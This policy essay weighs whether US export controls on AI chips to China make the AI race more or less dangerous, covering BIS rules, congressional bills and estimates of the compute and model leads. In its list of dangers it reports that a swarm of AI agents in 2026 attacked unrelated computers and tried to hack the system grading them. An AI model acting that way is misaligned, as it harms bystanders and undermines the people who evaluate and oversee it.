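# Do US chip export controls on China make the AI race more or less dangerous?

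## What the chip controls are and what an AI race is

US chip controls ban the supply of advanced AI chips to China or require a government licence for it. They also cover the machines that make such chips and, since November 2026, remote access, which means renting the chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export licences, issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since.

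Supporters say the controls keep American developers far enough ahead that they can slow down and work on safety. Critics say that denying China chips hardens the rivalry, pushes China to build its own chip industry faster, and gives both sides a reason to hurry. The answer depends partly on how much AI development needs chips that only a few companies can make.

### Why AI needs so many chips, and who makes them

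An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and each adjustment takes an enormous number of calculations. Compute is the processing power used for these calculations, and it comes from chips housed in data centres.

In January 2025 US regulators set the threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, though developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take one H100 about 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, and would take 30,000 of them about three months.

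Ordinary processors are poorly suited to AI because they do only a few calculations at once, while an AI chip does thousands of multiplications in parallel. An AI chip also needs fast memory and fast connections to other chips, or it sits idle waiting for data. Developers use the same hardware to run finished models for users and to do the experiments that lead to the next model. A country short of chips can make up some of the shortfall with better algorithms, but it still has less computing power for training, experiments and serving users.

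Few companies can make the parts. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, competing with Google and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. It owns no factory for making the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

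Most of these companies are not American. Washington's main legal tool for controlling their sales is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories use many American tools, so a chip it makes for a Chinese customer can need a US licence. Washington has relied more on persuasion to restrict lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

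### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The October 2022 rule restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly but calculated nearly as fast.

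BIS responded in October 2023 with a second package of rules. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the package as closing loopholes in the first rule. It replaced the link-speed test with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia again designed a chip to stay within the limits, the H20, which scored about 2,400 but kept very fast memory. This made it weak for training and rather good for running finished models. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled items.

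In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration expanded its chip controls from restrictions on China to worldwide licensing. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually known as the diffusion rule, sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases and for the first time controlled model weights as well as hardware. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the weights control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's text remained in the regulations for another year and a half.

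The Trump administration's policy on individual chips also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China required a licence, which amounted to a ban. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. The H200's TPP is between six and seven times that of the H20.

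The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law in January, replacing a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The rule requires that sales to China take no factory capacity away from American customers, that the buyer show adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. The change has had little effect so far. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

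### The November 2026 rule

These rules governed where a chip went, but not who used it. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS partly closed this gap with guidance that chips going to a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever the company is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Data centres without a Chinese parent could still rent chips to Chinese customers.

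The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes after the tenants. It is an "interim final rule", which means that it applies at once while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster set out its main provisions:

- Exporting advanced chips to any country now requires a licence if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across sites linked to work as one.
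- The same holds if the owner changes the use later. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese one needs a licence.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because of the risk that buyers there pass them on. Qualifying buyers with a US parent are exempt.
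- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not an AI chip.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, roughly a fortieth of the cluster in the calculation above. A Chinese company could apparently still rent computing power below this threshold at each of several unconnected sites. That would be enough for small experiments and for serving users, but not for one large training run.

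The rule has gaps and faces at least one legal dispute. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not chips that stay in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's new claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and many operators had relied on the old opinions when they entered into those rentals. The licence requirement also does not stop smugglers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believes smuggling is happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). China's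 Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

An administration can use regulation to reverse any control it imposed that way, as happened with the H20 chip within three months. Members of Congress want to write parts of the policy into law by adding them to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 5 December 2026, three bills are close to being added to it, but none is law yet.

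The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines. According to Faisal, it would restrict sales of equipment from ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron, give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls, and require the companies to ask for US permission before servicing restricted tools already in China.

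The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether an exported chip has been diverted, such as location signals or audits at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and the audits need only be "periodic", so a buyer who knows the date could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the second objection doesn't depend on it.

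Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the bills needed to go into the package. The bills may still be left out, since Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of last year's defence bill.

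### From military uses to frontier AI

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules in 2023, it said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to obtain "critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". It was particularly concerned about supercomputers, which the 2022 rule had named in its title.

By January 2025 the purpose of the controls had widened. A control that starts at 10^26 training operations selects models by their likely capability, regardless of their intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (November 2026) went further in its wording, referring to "super intelligence" chips and servers throughout. It says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Morrison Foerster now describes the whole effort since 2022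 as an attempt to limit the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier models, "for military and civilian purposes".

The shift is mainly one of emphasis. Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and the 2026 announcement still justifies the controls on national security grounds. It does not mention gaining time for safety work. Other supporters of the controls offer that justification, but the rule does not require American companies to use their lead for safety work.

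### What makes it a race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing capability. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their nearest Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Competition between such companies becomes the kind of AI race that worries safety researchers when each side expects a large advantage from reaching some level of capability first and can get there sooner by taking less care. The winner gets the gains from haste, but an accident or a misused model may harm everyone, including people in countries that were never in the race. If taking less care didn't save time, the competition might be wasteful or unpleasant, but it would not make the technology more dangerous.

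Safety effort is the time, compute and staff that a developer puts into finding and fixing the ways its model could do harm. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and OpenAI says it spent about six months of that time making the model safer. More than fifty outside experts tried to get the model to help with dangerous tasks, such as making weapons or hacking, and the company retrained it on what they found and tested it again. That work used engineers and chips that could have been used to develop a successor, and a rival with an equally good model and fewer scruples could have been selling it by autumn 2022.

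A company cuts corners when it does less safety work than it would have chosen to do without a rival close behind. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the company would have done without that rival. A company that tests for six weeks instead of six months may be racing, or it may have learned to test faster.

American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also race one another, and export controls on China do not widen the gaps between them.

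## Split the question into claims that can be checked

An AI race can end badly in several ways, and a chip control that makes one of them less likely can make another more likely. How someone judges the controls therefore depends on which danger they have in mind and what policy they would replace the controls with.

### Four dangers

- Loss of control: an AI system pursues goals its developer never intended, and people cannot stop it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.
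- Misuse: someone uses a working system to do harm, for example to design a biological weapon.
- War: one country attacks another because it fears what the other is about to build, or because AI has made a crisis harder to manage.
- Domination: the country with the best AI uses it to impose its will on the rest. Writers on the subject call a lead large enough for this a decisive strategic advantage.

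Other lists differ a little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists being overtaken, war and loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds two slower dangers: repeated disruptions that wear a society down until it collapses, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems. These two dangers probably depend more on how fast AI arrives than on which country has it first.

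If the controls work as their supporters hope and leave China years behind, Chinese domination becomes less likely but American domination becomes more likely, which a reader in Brazil may not consider an improvement. Misuse may fall, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and weaker models are less useful to terrorists.

War could become more likely. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo thinks Beijing might move against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Those companies use chips made in Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues take the risk seriously but give reasons for doubt: politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

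People who agree on all the facts can still reach different verdicts on a control if they weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 4 per cent to 2 and raises the chance of war from 1 per cent to 2, with everything else unchanged. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should support the control, while someone who thinks war three times as bad should oppose it.

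### More dangerous than what?

People who call the controls dangerous, or say they keep the world safe, often don't say what they are comparing the controls with. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a choice between strict denial and "flood the zone", which means selling American technology so widely that it becomes the world standard. Washington could also keep the present rules, which are looser than strict denial, or trade them for an agreement with Beijing.

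The choice of comparison can change the answer. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the important question about the controls was where the United States would be without them. That compares the controls with free sale since 2022. Chhabra also asked for tighter rules, but evidence that the controls worked better than free sale would have would not show that tightening them helps. The next restriction may add little to the US lead and still cause a good deal of offence.

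The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class chips is an example. The administration had already ruled out those sales by the time Chhabra testified, so the ban would mainly stop a president from reversing that decision. It would also stop him from offering the chips to Beijing as part of a deal while the ban lasted.

Selling chips freely from 2027 is also a different policy from having sold them freely since 2022. Huawei would keep what it has learned in the meantime, and Chinese officials would still know that Washington can cut off the supply.

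*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues for exchanging "throttling" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development. China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to win a mutual deal. Chip controls could serve this purpose only if Beijing believed that Washington would ease them in return for pacing. Beijing has little reason to believe this if the controls are meant to preserve a US lead for as long as possible.

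In a gentler version, the US would offer the agreement first and impose controls only if China refused, so that China would know what the controls were for. But China would keep any chips it bought during the talks.

### The case for denial

As an argument about safety, the case for denial has four links:

1. The controls give American developers a lead over Chinese ones.
2. The lead gives them slack, meaning time they can spend on something other than staying ahead.
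3. They spend the slack on safety.
4. The gain in safety outlasts the lead.

Amodei is the best-known advocate of denial among AI developers, but his most widely read essay on it, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argues instead that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He published it in January 2025, the week after DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's. He was responding to the many people who took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

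He wrote that American companies would certainly have those chips, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from having them too. If China got them, it might put more of its AI to military use than the United States did and take the lead in everything. If China didn't get them, only America and its allies would have AI systems of this kind, at least for a time. They could use those systems to build better ones and perhaps make their lead permanent. He was not very worried about smuggling at this scale. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 restricted or nearly restricted chips, worth about $1 billion, and a buyer can hide a purchase of that size but not one of $100 billion.

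This argument about domination holds only if the controls create a lead and the lead matters militarily. It does not depend on American companies doing more safety work.

Amodei made the argument about slack in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front, but if the two countries were level, neither could stop without falling behind. A country can also stay ahead by building faster, but that uses up the time it needs to be careful, whereas holding back the rival does not. He called this a guess and said it might be futile.

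Amodei was also thinking about domestic politics. Opponents of American AI laws say that China will win if the United States slows down, and he thought they were right. He believed a lead would give the United States room to regulate. Nothing can bind both the United States and China the way a law can bind every American company.

Companies or governments will want to keep some of the lead in reserve. If they insist on staying a year ahead, a two-year lead gives them a year of slack and a one-year lead gives them none. The effect of the controls is also only the part of the lead they created. If American developers would have been 18 months ahead without the controls and are two years ahead with them, the controls added six months.

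Chip controls directly affect the compute lead, which is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Slack depends instead on the model lead, which is measured in months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute lead with a lead of one to two years. Theft could make the model lead much shorter than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, though a thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale.

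By September 2026 Amodei thought extra time had become more valuable. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models show many of the faults that worry him. He believes another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

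Amodei's essay argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that point China would be ahead, which he calls a "grave danger". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage. Amodei cites the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had described China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

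Bauschard asks what exactly China would be leading in, since a country with higher benchmark scores still needs factories, minerals and engineers to build drones. Anyone who relies on the domination argument needs to answer this question. Bauschard is less fair when he says Amodei assumes Chinese AI would obey its government. In the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and treats military domination as the result if they avoided that.

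The last link gets the least attention. Safety work done during a lead could keep protecting people after the lead ends if Chinese developers adopted it, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods. Or the United States could make its lead permanent, in which case the argument about safety depends on the argument about domination. If neither happens, a Chinese developer builds the same dangerous system 18 months later without the safeguards. The controls will then have delayed the accident, which helps if the world uses the delay to prepare.

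### The case against denial

Critics of denial also describe a chain:

1. Denial makes China more hostile.
2. Hostility makes both countries build faster.
3. China builds its own supply of chips.
4. Limits on AI become harder to agree on or enforce later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the fullest account of why speed is dangerous. They define racing as basing one's decisions about AI on the goal of reaching AGI first. A racing country refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its rivals. Chip controls only try to slow rivals, and Amodei wants to combine them with a slowdown at home, so an argument against racing is not necessarily an argument against the controls.

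The paper models the choice as a game between two countries. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| What the countries do | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing say a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter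 what. They think no country can be certain of that, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

Controls could make racing more or less likely in this game. Beijing might take a chip ban as proof that the United States is racing, and race in response. Or the ban might leave China unable to race effectively, so that the United States would lose little by holding back alone. Knowing the payoffs is not enough to predict which of these would happen.

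The paper also explains how racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of development, a model that would have been the most capable in existence for a year is the most capable for only six months. Researchers then have half as long to study it or use it as a research tool, so they will have done less safety work by the time a stronger model replaces it.

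Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slower AI development means slower safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that laws, treaties and public debate don't speed up with AI development in the same way. They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a test is of little use to a developer under too much pressure from rivals to stop when a model fails it. Amodei would agree with most of this. He and the critics of denying China chips disagree about whether doing so lengthens or shortens the time available.

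That depends partly on how fast China is already developing AI. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, and in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, hostile measures could start a race that otherwise wouldn't happen. If Chinese developers are already moving as fast as their chips allow, more hostility can't speed them up much, and having fewer chips will slow them down.

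Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who writes that he has to join "the cruel arms race". He says this is because other companies would develop their models even if he slacked off, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI. This is one engineer's account, and he attributes his haste to competition between companies, so it does not show that the chip controls made him work faster.

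China's effort to supply itself with chips doesn't depend on hostility, because a company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has an ordinary commercial reason to buy Huawei's. Critics often combine this with the separate claim that scarcity leads Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may have accelerated China's progress in this way. Amodei disputes this, arguing that DeepSeek did not have far fewer chips than its American rivals and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations.

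The two sides disagree less about chip manufacturing than they seem to. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which he called "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the late 2030s should worry much more about a Chinese chip industry that the controls helped to build.

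Export controls could make it harder to agree on limits to AI later. Washington cannot threaten to withhold chips that China makes for itself. The Cairo Review argues that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China's participation, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. Successful controls could also make a deal harder for the United States to accept. If both countries agreed to stop at the same level of capability, the United States would have to wait for China to catch up, and would give up more if its lead were larger.

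Supporters of denial can answer that such a deal is unlikely whatever happens to the controls, that selling China more chips would do little to bring it about, and that the lead is useful if no deal is reached.

Renting chips to Chinese companies might preserve more US leverage than selling them or refusing to supply them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei was less worried about rented chips because the United States can cut off access at once, whereas a country that owns chips can "make model after model". He still wanted to stop large-scale rental eventually, and by September 2026 he was asking for a crackdown.

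The cases for and against denial depend on their claims in different ways. The safety argument for denial requires all four of its links to hold. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time. The argument about domination needs fewer steps, so a supporter can lose the argument about slack and still favour the controls. The case against denial has separate branches, because hostility could lead to war without making anyone build faster, and a Chinese chip industry could weaken American leverage without any hostility.

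### Who is making the arguments

Anthropic sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported by Stan. It also buys a lot of computing power, and gains if Chinese companies cannot bid for the same chips. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter controls and said Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei proposed a general slowdown while his company was leading the market and preparing to go public.

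Some facts count against a purely commercial explanation. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, giving up customers. Amodei's views have also changed, which is awkward for him. According to the Cairo Review, he warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Nvidia wants to sell chips. It argues that refusing to sell to China creates customers for Huawei, which may well be true, but a company in its position would say so even if it were false. Chinese officials and developers want access to the chips and have reason to stress how much offence the controls cause.

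### The evidence each link needs

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls create a lead | American models are further ahead than they would have been with free chip sales | Chinese models stay just as close through distillation, smuggling or better methods |
| The lead gives slack | Developers or lawmakers accept a delay because China is far behind | American companies race one another just as hard whatever China does |
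| Developers spend the slack on safety | Safety staff, computing power and testing time grow with the lead | Developers use the time and chips to build the next model sooner |
| The gain outlasts the lead | Chinese developers adopt the safety methods, or other defences improve in time | Chinese developers reach the same capability later without safeguards |
| Denial raises hostility | Beijing changes course after a control, in ways it had not already planned | Beijing's hostile measures follow plans older than the controls |
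| Hostility raises speed | Chinese AI spending or release schedules jump after a control, beyond what commercial competition explains | Chinese developers were already going as fast as their chips allowed |
| China builds its own supply | Chinese chip output exceeds what plans from before October 2022 would have produced | Output matches or falls short of those plans |
| Later limits become harder | Beijing rejects terms it would once have accepted, or no longer needs foreign chips | Beijing accepts limits in order to get the controls lifted |

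## Measure how much lead the controls create

In late 2026 the United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, and its best public models are roughly six to nine months ahead of China's. Slack depends on the lead in months, so the useful figure is how many of those months the controls added.

### The compute lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, about seven times China's share of about 10 per cent, which includes the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI works from customs records, which are unusually informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them. In the first half of 2026 the US share rose to 78 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026),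 *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

Other estimates fall on both sides of seven to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the United States at five times China's AI compute, with about 75 per cent of the world's total against China's 15 and 10 for all other countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten uses ten to one. Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count, such as whether a chip that Microsoft owns in Malaysia counts as American or Malaysian.

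National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual US and Chinese developers. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

Satellite images offer a partial check on these figures. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. It estimates that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that rates every chip by its peak speed relative to an H100, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

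### The model lead

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered hacking, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. CAISI combines the results using a method borrowed from exam scoring, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It then looks for the date when American models reached the same score.

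Epoch AI does something similar with its own index of benchmark results. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. According to Seth, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the gap at six to nine months in July 2026. Dan Wang repeated that range in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The gap varies with the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a fair proxy for the gap between the US and China.

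### Three common errors

- Counting chips sold as chips in use. A chip may sit in a warehouse until its buyer has electricity for it, or belong to one company and do another's work. The number of chips also says little about their quality: China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, according to 何. Even computing power is a rating on paper. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of compute by rated speed, which may not match real performance.
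- Reading a benchmark gap as a capability gap. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at designing web pages in a public ranking. The headline was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how it did at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, and the best American models did so in about 20. Those tests cover only hacking,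 so they don't settle the overall gap either.
- Comparing public models when developers are holding back stronger ones. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026. Suppose an American developer has an unreleased model six months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese developer publishes everything at once. A public gap of seven months then hides a real gap of 13. If American developers delay releases for safety's sake, the public gap shrinks even though they have lost no ground.

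### From a ratio to months

Suppose both countries' compute doubles every d months and the United States has R times as much as China. China reaches today's American level after log2(R) doublings, which take d × log2(R) months. With R = 10 and d = 6, that is 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months.

The right value of d depends on which kind of compute is measured. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling about every five months, according to Epoch AI. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the new chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table gives the resulting lead in months.

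| Compute ratio R | Training runs (doubling in 5.2 months) | Total stock (7 months) | New chips (9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (one developer against another) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| 7 (Epoch AI's national estimate) | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 (Astral Codex Ten's) | 17 | 23 | 30 |

The last column is probably the best guide to 2027, because the total stock cannot keep growing at a faster rate than the additions to it. When the stock grows more slowly, the same ratio amounts to a longer lead in months.

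These figures are the longest lead that each compute ratio can create if the two countries' compute grows equally fast and only compute matters. If China's compute grows more slowly than America's, China will take longer to catch up than the table shows.

### Why the model lead is shorter

According to the middle column, a sevenfold compute lead should produce a model lead of about 20 months, but the observed lead is about seven. The most benign explanation is that methods improve and spread. Researchers publish much of what they learn, and a better training method helps a Chinese developer as much as an American one. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Combined with the seven-month doubling from hardware, this doubles what a developer can do every 1/(1/7 + 1/8) = 3.7 months, so a sevenfold compute lead is worth only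 ten and a half months.

A country with less compute can also concentrate it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A Chinese developer can put most of its chips into one good model by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. The model then looks competitive on benchmarks, which don't measure those cutbacks.

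Distillation lets a developer get some of the benefit of a rival's compute without having the chips. According to Seth, Chhabra said the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not used distillation. By his figures, distillation roughly halves the lead. He also said American developers were closing millions of accounts a week that aided it. Chhabra works for a company that wants distillation stopped, and his estimate depends on how good Chinese models would be without it, which nobody has observed.

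Kimi K3's uneven results are at least consistent with his account. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the results with an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. American developers train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, so a company copying those models' outputs would get many good examples of web pages but few of attacks. But Moonshot may also have put less work into K3's hacking ability.

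These explanations overlap, so their effects can't simply be added up. Parrack's ratio between individual developers, combined with the growth of training runs, gives a lead of nine months without any adjustment for distillation.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling shortens the lead by making R smaller. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips are in China, based partly on private sources. They also cite public trade data, in which China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where the product was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

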